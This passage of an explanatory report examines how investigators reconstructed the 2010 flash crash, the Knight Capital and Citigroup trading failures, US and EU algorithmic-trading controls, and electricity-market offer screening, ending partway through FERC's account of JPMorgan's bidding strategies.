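Nothing comparable existed for shares, so investigators had to combine separate audit trails, brokers' trade reports and market data feeds. The SEC has described this work as cumbersome and prone to error. Staff had to convert the sources to one format and then match their records, but some sources shared no identifying field, or recorded the shared field too coarsely. Where automatic matching failed, people had to link the records by hand.

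The staff interviewed firms to learn why their software had paused and what their risk managers feared, because trade records could not show either. They also used the interviews to confirm how selling had passed from futures to shares.

On June 10, before it had the full explanation, the SEC approved a rule that halted trading in any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Circuit breakers for the whole market already existed, but the fall on May 6 had not been large enough to trigger them.

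### The regulators' explanation: one large seller

The joint report identified the fund company's program as the first step in the chain of events that led to the crash. It did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The same company had made a sale of at least that size within the previous year. For that earlier sale, it used a mixture of manual orders and programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on May 6.

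The staff also compared buying and selling by traders who were building or reducing lasting positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought only about 50,000. The fund's program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, the sellers would have sold about 45,000 contracts, fewer than the buyers bought. This supports the regulators' explanation, but some of those buyers probably bought only because the price had dropped.

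CME disagreed. In May, Duffy (2010) had already told the US Senate on the exchange's behalf that its markets functioned properly. After the report came out, CME pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The second figure is a weak defence, since the company had set the program to sell 9% of volume. A share of volume also understates the pressure from a seller when much of the remaining volume is traders passing the same contracts back and forth. CME argued more convincingly that the market had been falling long before 2:32, which the joint report also accepted.

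### What sixteen high-frequency accounts did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the E-mini trades of more than 15,000 accounts to find out whether the firms that normally stand between buyers and sellers had changed their behaviour during the crash. Several of the researchers had worked for the CFTC, and an early version of their analysis contributed to the joint report.

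They chose these "intermediaries" by how each account had traded on May 3, 4 and 5, so that nothing an account did on May 6 could affect its label. An account had to pass three tests:

- It traded at least ten contracts on at least one of the three days.
- Its net position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of the contracts it had traded.
- Its minute-by-minute holdings typically strayed from that closing position by no more than 0.5% of its daily volume.

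The 16 most active accounts that passed were classed as "High Frequency Traders", and the others as "Market Makers". The high-frequency accounts did 34% of all trading on the three earlier days and 29% on May 6.

For each group, Kirilenko and colleagues then estimated how its holdings moved with the price, second by second:

Δ*y*ₜ = α + φΔ*y*ₜ₋₁ + δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + Σβᵢ Δ*p*ₜ₋ᵢ + εₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the number of contracts the group holds at second *t*, Δ*p* is the price change, and the sum runs over the current second and the 20 before it. The coefficients βᵢ show whether the group tends to buy or sell as the price rises. To test whether this tendency changed, the researchers added a second set of coefficients that applied only while the price was crashing, and a third for the recovery.

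For the high-frequency accounts, only one of the extra coefficients for the crash was statistically significant, so their trading pattern had not detectably changed, whereas the Market Makers' pattern had. Neither group could hold much of the 75,000-contract sale. The high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500.

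The high-frequency accounts also tended to trade just ahead of price changes. On the three ordinary days, they did 34% of the buying that consumed standing sell orders. They bought 58% of the last 100 contracts sold before the price ticked up, but only 15% of the first 100 at the new price. Kirilenko and colleagues compare this to "sniping", in which a fast trader takes a slower trader's offer before the slower trader can update it.

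This behaviour looked the same on May 6 as on the previous three days, so an anomaly detector trained on those days would probably not have flagged these accounts during the crash. They sold when their holdings grew too large, as usual, but this time few others wanted to buy.

How much blame high-frequency traders bear depends on which version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues one reads. In 2011, the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by their response to the selling. In the 2014 version, they wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the abstract of the final version, they reported only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change. These statements are compatible, but people can quote them for opposite purposes. The last is the easiest to defend, because holdings and prices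 affect each other and the study's regression can't separate cause from effect.

### The orders Navinder Sarao cancelled

On April 21, 2015, the US Department of Justice announced 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation, against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He had modified commercial trading software to place and cancel orders automatically.

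According to the charges, Sarao posted sell orders for roughly 3,600 contracts, worth about $200 million, on the day of the crash, and his software replaced or modified them some 19,000 times before he cancelled them. Other traders, seeing so much apparently for sale, might lower their prices or hold off buying, and Sarao could profit from the price movement. The CFTC held that he was "at least significantly responsible for the order imbalances" in the futures market.

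Kirilenko and colleagues could not have found this because they had no data on orders that never traded. The joint report did not mention it. Proving it required a record of each order and cancellation, linked to one account, and evidence of the trader's intent. That evidence came partly from how he had set up his software.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. The plea established that he manipulated the market, but not how much he contributed to the crash. He had used the program for more than two hours that day but switched it off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, so if he helped cause the crash, he did so by discouraging buyers beforehand. His orders were also worth about a twentieth of the fund company's sale and were never filled, whereas the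 fund company sold its contracts.

The three accounts can therefore all be partly right. Sarao may have driven away some buyers, the fund company supplied most of the extra selling, and the high-frequency traders could not hold enough to absorb it. The fund company's program is the strongest candidate for the main cause, because only it was large enough to explain the gap between sellers and buyers.

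### VPIN, a disputed early warning

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed a measure, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading (VPIN), that they believed could have given a warning of the crash. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, and one-sided trading suggests that this is happening. If the losses continue, market makers may leave the market.

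To calculate VPIN, one divides trading into "buckets" that each contain the same number of contracts, *V*. A bucket may fill in seconds in a busy market or take many minutes in a quiet one. In each bucket τ, *V*ᴮ is the volume that buyers initiated and *V*ˢ the volume that sellers initiated. Over the last *n* buckets,

VPIN = Σ |*V*ˢ_τ − *V*ᴮ_τ| / (*nV*)

The result runs from 0, when buying and selling balance in each bucket, to 1, when every bucket is entirely one-sided. Take buckets of 1,000 contracts and *n* = 4:

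| Bucket | Buyers initiated | Sellers initiated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 450 | 550 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 700 | 400 |
| 4 | 100 | 900 | 800 |
| 5 | 50 | 950 | 900 |

After four buckets, VPIN is 1,500 / 4,000 = 0.375. When the fifth fills, the first drops out, and VPIN rises to 2,200 / 4,000 = 0.55. For the E-mini, Easley and his co-authors made each bucket one-fiftieth of an average day's volume and averaged over 50 buckets. In *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011), they reported abnormal VPIN levels in the hours before the crash and said VPIN had reached a historic high before prices collapsed.

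Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that VPIN reached its all-time high after the crash, not before it, and that it predicted short-term volatility poorly. Its limited predictive power came mainly from a mechanical link with the pace of trading.

The link arises from how Easley and his co-authors estimated who had initiated the trades. They divided the price change over each short interval, such as a minute, by the usual size of such changes, then used a bell curve to convert the result into the share of volume that was buying. If the price fell by one standard deviation, they counted 16% of that minute's volume as buying and 84% as selling, an imbalance of 68%. If a bucket takes two quiet minutes to fill, with equal volume in each, and the price falls by one standard deviation and then rises by one, the two imbalances cancel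 and the bucket scores zero. If trading speeds up and the bucket fills within the first minute, it scores 68%. VPIN can therefore rise simply because people are trading faster.

Easley and his co-authors rejected the findings in a rejoinder the same year. They objected that Andersen and Bondarenko had not applied VPIN as designed, and that it was meant to detect harmful order flow, not to forecast volatility in general. Andersen and Bondarenko answered that, with more standard ways of classifying trades, VPIN behaved opposite to how its inventors described.

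The critics have the stronger argument. CME's trade records flag which side initiated each trade, so a regulator who has them does not need to guess from prices. If VPIN's warning disappears when trades are classified more accurately, it was probably caused by errors in the guesses. Even if the warning was real, one crash is little evidence of how often VPIN reaches the same level on days when nothing happens.

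### The Consolidated Audit Trail and its critics

The SEC ordered the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in response to the crash. With it, investigators no longer have to match separate share-trading records by hand, and they can look for spoofing across venues and brokers. Had the CAT existed on May 6, it would have shown which firms withdrew their orders in SPY or Procter & Gamble, and in what sequence.

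The Consolidated Audit Trail does not cover index futures. It would omit both the fund company's E-mini sales and Sarao's cancelled orders, so anyone reconstructing a similar crash today would still have to combine the SEC's data with the CFTC's. It also does not record a program's settings, such as the instruction to sell 9% of volume regardless of price.

Cost has been one of the main complaints. In 2016, the SEC estimated that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial 2025 budget was over $248 million, partly because trading had grown far beyond the forecast. After cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million. Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026) puts the annual savings from the March amendment at $50–70 million compared with the 2025 budget. Some of the savings come from ending routine provisional links between order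 events.

Funding has been a separate dispute. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains. The SEC replaced it with a two-year arrangement that splits the cost of each trade evenly between the exchange or FINRA and the brokers on either side. Industry groups challenged the new arrangement in court in March 2026.

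Critics also objected to a single database of what investors buy and sell, and the SEC responded by gradually relaxing the requirement to collect personal data. In 2020, it let the operators stop collecting individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025, it let them stop collecting the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. The January 2026 amendment made these changes permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and allowed the operators to delete the customer details they already held. Investors have also challenged the SEC's authority to require the system, in a Texas case that the court put on hold until July 2026.

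Removing the names reduces the harm a data theft could do. That seems worth the extra requests investigators have to make, since the system's main purpose is reconstruction.

The securities industry now mostly wants the SEC to run the CAT itself. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the industry's trade association, blames the current governance for "insular decision making" and cost overruns, and asks the SEC to fund the system from its own budget. The SEC's November proposal would do much of this. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information directly to the SEC or a contractor. The proposal would also, as National Law Review notes, apply some clock-synchronization requirements to the exchanges for the first time, which matters because the worst of a crash can last only 15 seconds.

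The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. Before the proposal, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that changes were unlikely until late 2027.

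## Unheeded warnings at Knight Capital and Citigroup

Investigators of the flash crash spent months combining records from many firms and venues. Knight Capital and Citigroup, by contrast, each had the key records in-house while their mistakes happened, and their own software was producing warnings. Knight, a US broker, lost over $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading on August 1, 2012. Citigroup's London trading arm sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake on May 2, 2022.

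### Knight's 97 e-mails

In 2012, Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its routing software, SMARS, took "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other venues until it had filled each parent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure back nine years:

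1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a routing function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a parent order was complete. It did not test Power Peg again.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on August 1. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
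4. In the last days of July, Knight installed the new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers. A technician missed the eighth, and Knight had no rule that a second person should check.

When the market opened, flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. SMARS turned 212 parent orders into over 4 million trades. This left Knight with unwanted long positions of $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's orders made up over half of the trading.

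The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when a separate batch of early orders reached SMARS. An internal system began e-mailing a group of Knight staff messages that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them by 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

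Knight's staff might have missed the problem even if they had read the warnings. Anyone who remembered that Knight had stopped using Power Peg years earlier could have taken the word "disabled" as good news. A message such as "Server 8 is running retired code. Take it out of service before 9:30" would have given the reader a specific action to take. Knight could have generated it by comparing the software on its eight servers.

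After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account had a limit of $2 million, and Knight was adding unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, a pace that would have exceeded the limit almost immediately. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, did not raise alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also had no link to the software that sent orders, so exceeding the limit did not stop them. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the trades behind the buildup were coming from.

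The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. Such a control could have warned staff, for example, that SMARS had bought 50,000 shares for an order of 500 and should be disconnected. Instead, technicians looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. Reasonably suspecting the latest change, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers too, and incoming orders now activated it.

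Knight paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to limit the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

The Citigroup trader worked on a desk that sells products tracking share indexes, and wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the software created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, supervises conduct in UK financial markets.)

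The trader checked the total, but in only one field. The price feed for that field was down, so the software substituted an index price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

Citigroup's order-entry software had two kinds of limit. A trader could not override a "hard block", but could dismiss a "soft block" after seeing a warning. The basket went through several controls:

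| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on the size of single orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejections for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspensions after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders with no suspension when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, mostly soft blocks, with only the first 18 visible. The trader could dismiss all the soft blocks at once without scrolling down, and did. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that the warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price data, it contained no figure, only the words "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". ("Wave notional" is the total value of a basket. The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank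 of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.)

A second pop-up then gave the correct value of what remained, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

Habit may partly explain why even this short, accurate warning failed. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had closed a similar pop-up and let through orders with the wrong price limits. That trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. A request to retype the basket's value before sending it would have been harder to dismiss by habit. The trader who entered the basket would presumably have typed 58 million, and the software could have refused the order because that figure did not match the basket's value.

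A hard block on the basket's total value would have needed no explanation. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, with the limit set at $4 billion by 2022, but Citigroup had never installed it in London. London also lacked a hard block on orders too large relative to a stock's usual daily volume, at least for orders sent through Citigroup's trading algorithms. The FCA found that either block would have stopped the whole basket.

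### Citigroup's monitoring teams

Once the orders reached the trading system, it generated 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order over $25 million. The alerts appeared on a screen that a dedicated team normally watched. That team was on leave and had handed over eight minutes earlier to colleagues whose main job was monitoring clients' orders. As share prices fell, the colleagues answered clients' questions, phoned other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause. Their own screen linked the 284 orders to a single desk and trader, but they did not connect the fall with Citigroup.

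A single alert could have replaced the 284, for example "One trader has $189 billion of sell orders in the market. Call the desk or cancel." Writing that alert would have required the orders' total value, which no individual alert contained.

A second team also monitored for disorderly trading, but its software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The second team e-mailed the first at 9:31, got no answer and followed up four hours later.

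By then the trader had found the mistake. At 9:07, the trader opened a risk screen to check a colleague's booking, expecting a positive exposure of $1.075 billion. The screen showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. The screen alerted the trader to the error after earlier warnings had failed to, probably because the trader expected a specific figure and saw one that contradicted it.

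Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares across 13 countries and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA wrote only that the sales "coincided with" the fall, but the timing strongly suggests that they contributed substantially to it. The damage could have been much worse, but the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day, so in 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in orders it had received.

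The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, for a combined £61.6 million according to the PRA. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling.

### Stopping a system and finding out why it failed

A person deciding whether to stop an automated system needs to know which system is trading, how far it has exceeded its limit and how to switch it off, but can look for the cause later. Knight's technicians did not need to know about the counter from 2005 to disconnect SMARS, and their attempt to diagnose the problem made matters worse.

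An investigator needs much more, such as the version of the code on each server, who approved it, all 711 warnings and what the staff believed at the time. Gathering this takes far longer. The SEC published its order on Knight after 14 months, and the UK regulators took two years over Citigroup. A detailed breakdown of how dozens of inputs contributed to an anomaly score may help an investigator but be useless to someone with ten seconds to decide.

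Stopping a system before anyone understands the problem leaves customers' orders unfilled, and in the flash crash many firms' automatic pauses removed buyers just when sellers needed them. But a limit can be set far above the size of ordinary orders and still catch gross errors. New York's $4 billion block was about 70 times the sale the London trader intended and less than 1% of the one the trader entered. When an order is large but plausible, a person needs to know why it was flagged, so a soft block with a few well-chosen facts makes more sense.

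Both firms also had warnings months in advance. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. At Citigroup, internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody in the region was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, and that erroneous orders might disrupt the market. The PRA considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's controls, though it acknowledged that Citigroup had fixed most of the issues its auditors and compliance staff had raised.

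### What the US and EU rules require

The main rules predate the failures they are meant to prevent. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the market access rule almost two years before Knight's losses. The EU's detailed requirements are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which also has a UK version. The table compares the EU regulation, as the Commission adopted it in 2016, with the US rule as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011).

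| | US market access rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits before an order leaves the firm** | Reject orders that exceed credit or capital thresholds for a customer or the whole firm, exceed price or size limits, or look like duplicates | Block orders beyond set prices, values or volumes; cap the number of messages; disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person restarts it |
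| **Testing** | No specific tests | Test in a separate environment before use; set cautious limits at launch; test each year with twice the peak message and trading volumes of the past six months; record who made and approved each material change |
| **Real-time alerts** | Send surveillance staff immediate reports of trades | Monitor all algorithmic trading; raise alerts within five seconds of the event |
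| **Emergency cancellation** | Not mentioned | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue |
| **Identifying the algorithm** | Not mentioned | Know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order |
| **Yearly review** | Chief executive certifies that the controls comply | Risk managers write a validation report, which senior management approves |

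The US rule also requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access in general. The SEC relied on this requirement to fault Knight for having no procedures for installing code or responding to incidents.

The EU's limit on repeated executions is the control best suited to Knight's failure, because it works without anyone diagnosing the fault and stays in force until a person decides otherwise. Emergency cancellation alone would have done less, because it withdraws waiting orders but cannot undo completed trades, and SMARS would have kept sending new orders. The EU regulation therefore separately requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down.

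The EU regulation also sets different deadlines for urgent alerts and those meant for investigation. Alerts about disorderly trading are due within five seconds. Alerts about possible market manipulation can wait until the next trading day, but the surveillance system must let staff replay and analyse the orders.

Testing each program separately can miss faults in how programs work together. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a check in one system because another system already performed it, and a software bug disabled further checks, including the one for duplicate orders. That May, Citigroup sent an exchange over a million orders in a single share, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's monitoring staff got no alert because one of the disabled checks was supposed to trigger it. The PRA criticised Citigroup for not testing how orders flowed from one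 system to the next.

### What regulators can and cannot see

Most of these controls operate inside the firm. A regulator can ask for the test records, the change log, the written description of the controls and the yearly review, but those documents are limited by what the firm itself understands. Knight's compliance staff mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. They were still adding important systems to the written description in July 2012. In March of that year, the chief executive had signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that it complied. The wording was accidental, and the chief executive had not noticed it.

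Under Article 48 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, exchanges must require their members to flag algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm and the person responsible. Regulators can obtain this information on request and use it to separate one algorithm's orders from the firm's other trading. This would help if a firm ran fifty strategies and only one was causing problems.

An identifier would have helped less in these two cases. Knight's eight servers all ran the same router, so a code for the router would not have singled out the faulty server. At Citigroup, an identifier would have pointed to the selling algorithm, which worked as intended. The error came from the software where the trader entered the order.

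Neither set of rules specifies the size of a limit. Citigroup had a hard block on individual orders, but the limit was $2 billion, which it cut to $250 million three days after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved too far. Citigroup loosened that control's threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and then forgot about it for two years. The rules also don't specify how many alerts a person should receive or what they should contain. Citigroup's 284 alerts arrived almost at once, so a five-second deadline would have made no difference.

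### Changes in 2025 and 2026

ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, published its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) on February 26, 2026. The briefing draws on a review of firms' controls that ESMA and national regulators began after the 2022 crash. The regulators found that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that practices varied and were not always robust.

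Several of its recommendations address what went wrong at Citigroup. Traders should have to take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. Multiple soft blocks should alert the staff who monitor trading in real time. Traders should not be able to get past a hard block by adjusting it or splitting the order, and any change to its settings should involve risk managers and compliance staff.

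ESMA also tried to settle what counts as one strategy. Some firms group many instruments and venues into a single strategy, while others claim to have thousands, which makes it hard for regulators to link bad behaviour to its source. ESMA defines a strategy as a set of decision logic that pursues a trading objective and produces observable behaviour. If firms adopt this definition, their algorithm records should be easier to compare.

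The US Consolidated Audit Trail records orders but not a firm's internal limits or the warnings its staff dismissed, and the changes made to it in 2025 and 2026 do not fill that gap.

ESMA suggests that firms using AI in their trading systems consider retesting whenever they retrain a model. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. EU rules already require compliance staff to have a general understanding of their firm's algorithms. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. It does not specify how to explain an algorithm or how to test whether an explanation is correct. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

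## Checking offers against costs in electricity markets

A cap on order size, like the one Citigroup lacked in London, catches gross errors but cannot show whether a price is reasonable. A reasonable price is hard to establish for a share but easier for a gas-fired power station's electricity, because anyone who knows how much gas the station burns and what gas costs can estimate the cost of production. Several US grid operators automatically compare power stations' offers with such estimates and replace some offers before they can set the market price.

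### How one power station can raise the price

In a US wholesale electricity auction, each seller states how much it can supply in a given hour and at what price per megawatt-hour (MWh). The grid operator's software accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough to meet demand. The most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for all accepted offers. Prices also vary by location, because power lines can carry only so much.

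An owner facing plenty of competition does best by offering close to its cost. Asking for more won't raise its income unless its own offer sets the price, and it risks not selling at all. But this changes when buyers cannot do without the owner's power station. Suppose they need 950 MWh in one hour, and sellers offer the following:

| Seller | Quantity (MWh) | Offer per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and nuclear plants | 500 | $5 |
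| Efficient gas plants | 300 | $30 |
| Older gas plant | 200 | $40 or $160 |
| Oil plant | 100 | $90 |

The older gas plant costs $40 per MWh to run. If its owner offers that price, it sells 150 MWh, sets the market price at $40 and just covers its costs. If the owner offers $160, the oil plant sells all its output first and the older gas plant sells only 50 MWh. But the market price is now $160, so the owner earns $6,000 more than its costs. The buyers' bill rises from $38,000 to $152,000.

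ISO New England (2025), which runs the grid and markets in the north-eastern US, calls a supplier "pivotal" if it offers more than the market has to spare. Here sellers offer 1,100 MWh in total, which leaves 150 MWh to spare. The older gas plant's owner offers 200 MWh, so it is pivotal.

### The conduct-and-impact test

ISO New England checks pivotal suppliers' offers in its real-time market, which settles prices and output shortly before delivery. The thresholds below come from the version of its tariff (the operator's rulebook) that took effect on February 28, 2025.

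1. **Estimate a reference offer.** This is roughly what the plant would ask for if it faced competition, here $40.
2. **Test the conduct.** An offer fails if it exceeds the reference by more than 300% or $100, whichever is lower. 300% of $40 is $120, so the $100 limit applies and the highest acceptable offer is $140. The $160 offer fails.
3. **Test the impact.** The software runs the auction again with $40 in place of $160. The market price is $160 in the first run and $40 in the second. The offer fails if it raised the price by more than 200% or $100, whichever is lower. 200% of $40 is $80, and the price rose by $120, so the offer fails again.
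4. **Replace the offer.** The software sets the offer to $40. The replacement lasts until the supplier has gone a full hour without being pivotal.

NYISO, the New York operator, uses the same 300% or $100 threshold for conduct.

The second test greatly reduces the number of interventions. If the oil plant could supply 200 MWh instead of 100, it would cover the whole shortfall, and the market price would be $90 even with the $160 offer in place. The older gas plant would no longer be pivotal, so the operator would not test it. If its owner also controlled 100 MWh of the efficient gas plants, it would be pivotal again and fail the conduct test, but the price would have risen by only $50, so the operator would accept the offer. This system measures harm before it intervenes, whereas most surveillance systems flag unusual behavior and leave an analyst to work out whether it did any harm.

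The impact test can miss offers that raise the price, though. ISO New England's tariff treats an offer as harmless if it is higher than the market price in both runs and the operator did not accept it. If the larger oil plant were offered at $150, the $160 offer would sell nothing but would still push the price from $40 to $150. The owner would earn an extra $110 on each MWh from its efficient plants, and the offer would pass the test as written.

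The thresholds get tighter where a supplier has more power over the price:

| Situation | How far an offer may exceed the reference | Limit for a $40 plant | Permitted price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal supplier | 300% or $100 | $140 | 200% or $100 |
| Plant in an area that congested power lines cut off from cheaper supply | 50% or $25 | $60 | 50% or $25 |
| Plant that the operator orders to run by hand, outside the auction | 10% | $44 | No impact test |

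The conduct test prevents extreme prices, but it does not keep offers close to cost. A pivotal supplier with costs of $40 can ask for $139 without failing the test, which in the first example would cost buyers about $94,000 in one hour. The usual weakness of fixed rules is worse here because the owner helps to calculate the reference, and so probably knows roughly where the threshold is.

### Where the reference comes from

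ISO New England has three ways to set a reference, and normally uses the first one for which it has enough data:

- **Past offers.** The mean or median, whichever is lower, of the offers it accepted from the plant in competitive periods over the last 90 days.
- **Past prices.** The average market price at the plant's location in the cheapest quarter of the hours it ran over the last 90 days, comparing peak hours with peak hours.
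- **Costs.** An estimate from the plant's fuel use and other expenses.

It adjusts the first two for changes in fuel prices. If the cost estimate is higher than either, it uses the cost estimate. The owner can also ask for the cost estimate on any given day. The formula is:

reference = (fuel per MWh × fuel price) + (emissions per MWh × allowance price) + variable operation and maintenance + opportunity cost

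Suppose that for each MWh, the older gas plant burns 10 units of gas at $3 a unit and spends $7 on emission allowances and $3 on maintenance. Its reference is then $40. If a cold spell triples the gas price to $9, the reference rises to $100, and an offer of $160 is well within the limit. A detector trained on last month's offers might flag every gas plant in the region that day.

Owners could abuse this by exaggerating what they pay for gas. ISO New England therefore uses the lower of the owner's submitted price and its own estimate, which it bases on current gas quotes, trading volumes and pipeline conditions.

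Opportunity cost is harder to check. A hydroelectric plant with limited water spends almost nothing to release it now, but gives up the chance to sell that electricity later at a higher price. Its cost therefore depends on a forecast, and two honest people can forecast differently. ISO New England requires owners to quantify these estimates and support them with analysis, which reduces the disagreement but does not remove it. Batteries raise the same problem, so reference levels should become harder to defend as storage replaces gas.

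### Why a known cost makes explanation easier

The operator can fully explain to an owner why it replaced the owner's offer by giving four numbers: the $40 reference, the $140 limit, and the prices of $160 and $40 in the two runs. The owner can dispute the reference with gas receipts. The test is an interpretable model, so it needs no post hoc explanation.

A share, unlike electricity, has no production cost to compare its price with, so a surveillance system usually compares a trader's behaviour with past behaviour or with other traders'. Nobody can rerun the stock market either. People still disagree about how far prices would have fallen in May 2010 without the fund company's program, because other traders would have acted differently. An electricity auction is a calculation with recorded inputs, so the operator can change one offer and recalculate the price exactly. This assumes that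 the other sellers would have made the same offers, which is reasonable for a single hour when the offers are already in.

The operator still doesn't learn why the owner asked for $160. The owner might have been trying to exploit a shortage, or might have mistyped the price. The reason matters for punishing the owner, but not for replacing the offer.

### How JPMorgan got round the auction

A conduct test of this kind only catches offers that are too high. Between 2010 and 2012, an energy-trading subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan made a great deal of money in California partly by making offers that were far too low. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes 12 bidding strategies that the subsidiary used there and in the Midwest. (FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, regulates US wholesale electricity markets.)

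Most of the strategies exploited "make-whole" payments. When an operator selects a plant and the market price doesn't cover what the owner asked for, the operator pays the difference. If the owner asked for $50 per MWh and the market price is $30, the operator pays the owner another $20 per MWh. This protects owners from losing money when they follow the operator's instructions. But California's operator based the payment on what the owner had asked for, not on what the plant cost to run.

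JPMorgan controlled old gas plants in southern California that were too expensive to run most of the time. Its first strategy, which began in September 2010, worked like this at one of them:

1. The plant could not run steadily below 91 megawatts. For this minimum output, JPMorgan asked for about $90 per MWh, twice the estimated cost and the most the rules allowed.
2. For everything above the minimum, up to about 225 megawatts, it offered −$30. In other words, it offered to pay the operator to take the electricity. Across the plant's full output, the average comes to about $19, well below the usual market price of $30 to $35. The day-ahead auction therefore selected the plant.
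3. On the day itself, JPMorgan offered to buy back the output above the minimum at slightly more than the expected market price. The operator often accepted and cut the plant to its minimum.
4. Under the payment formula, this cancelled most of the effect of the −$30 offers. The operator paid the full $90 for the minimum output, and JPMorgan also kept market revenue for the same electricity.

On September 22, 2010, one plant earned $71,962 from the market and spent $106,567 on gas and other operating costs, a loss of $34,605. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned the loss into a profit of $125,382.

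New England's current test for pivotal suppliers would not have stopped this strategy. An offer of −$30 cannot be too far above a reference, and the test allows offers of up to three times the reference cost for running at minimum output. The stricter limit of 1.25 times the reference, which applies in congested areas, would have caught the $90 offer.

Other strategies did include absurdly high offers, but JPMorgan combined them with something that forced the operator to accept:

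| What JPMorgan did | Why the operator was stuck |
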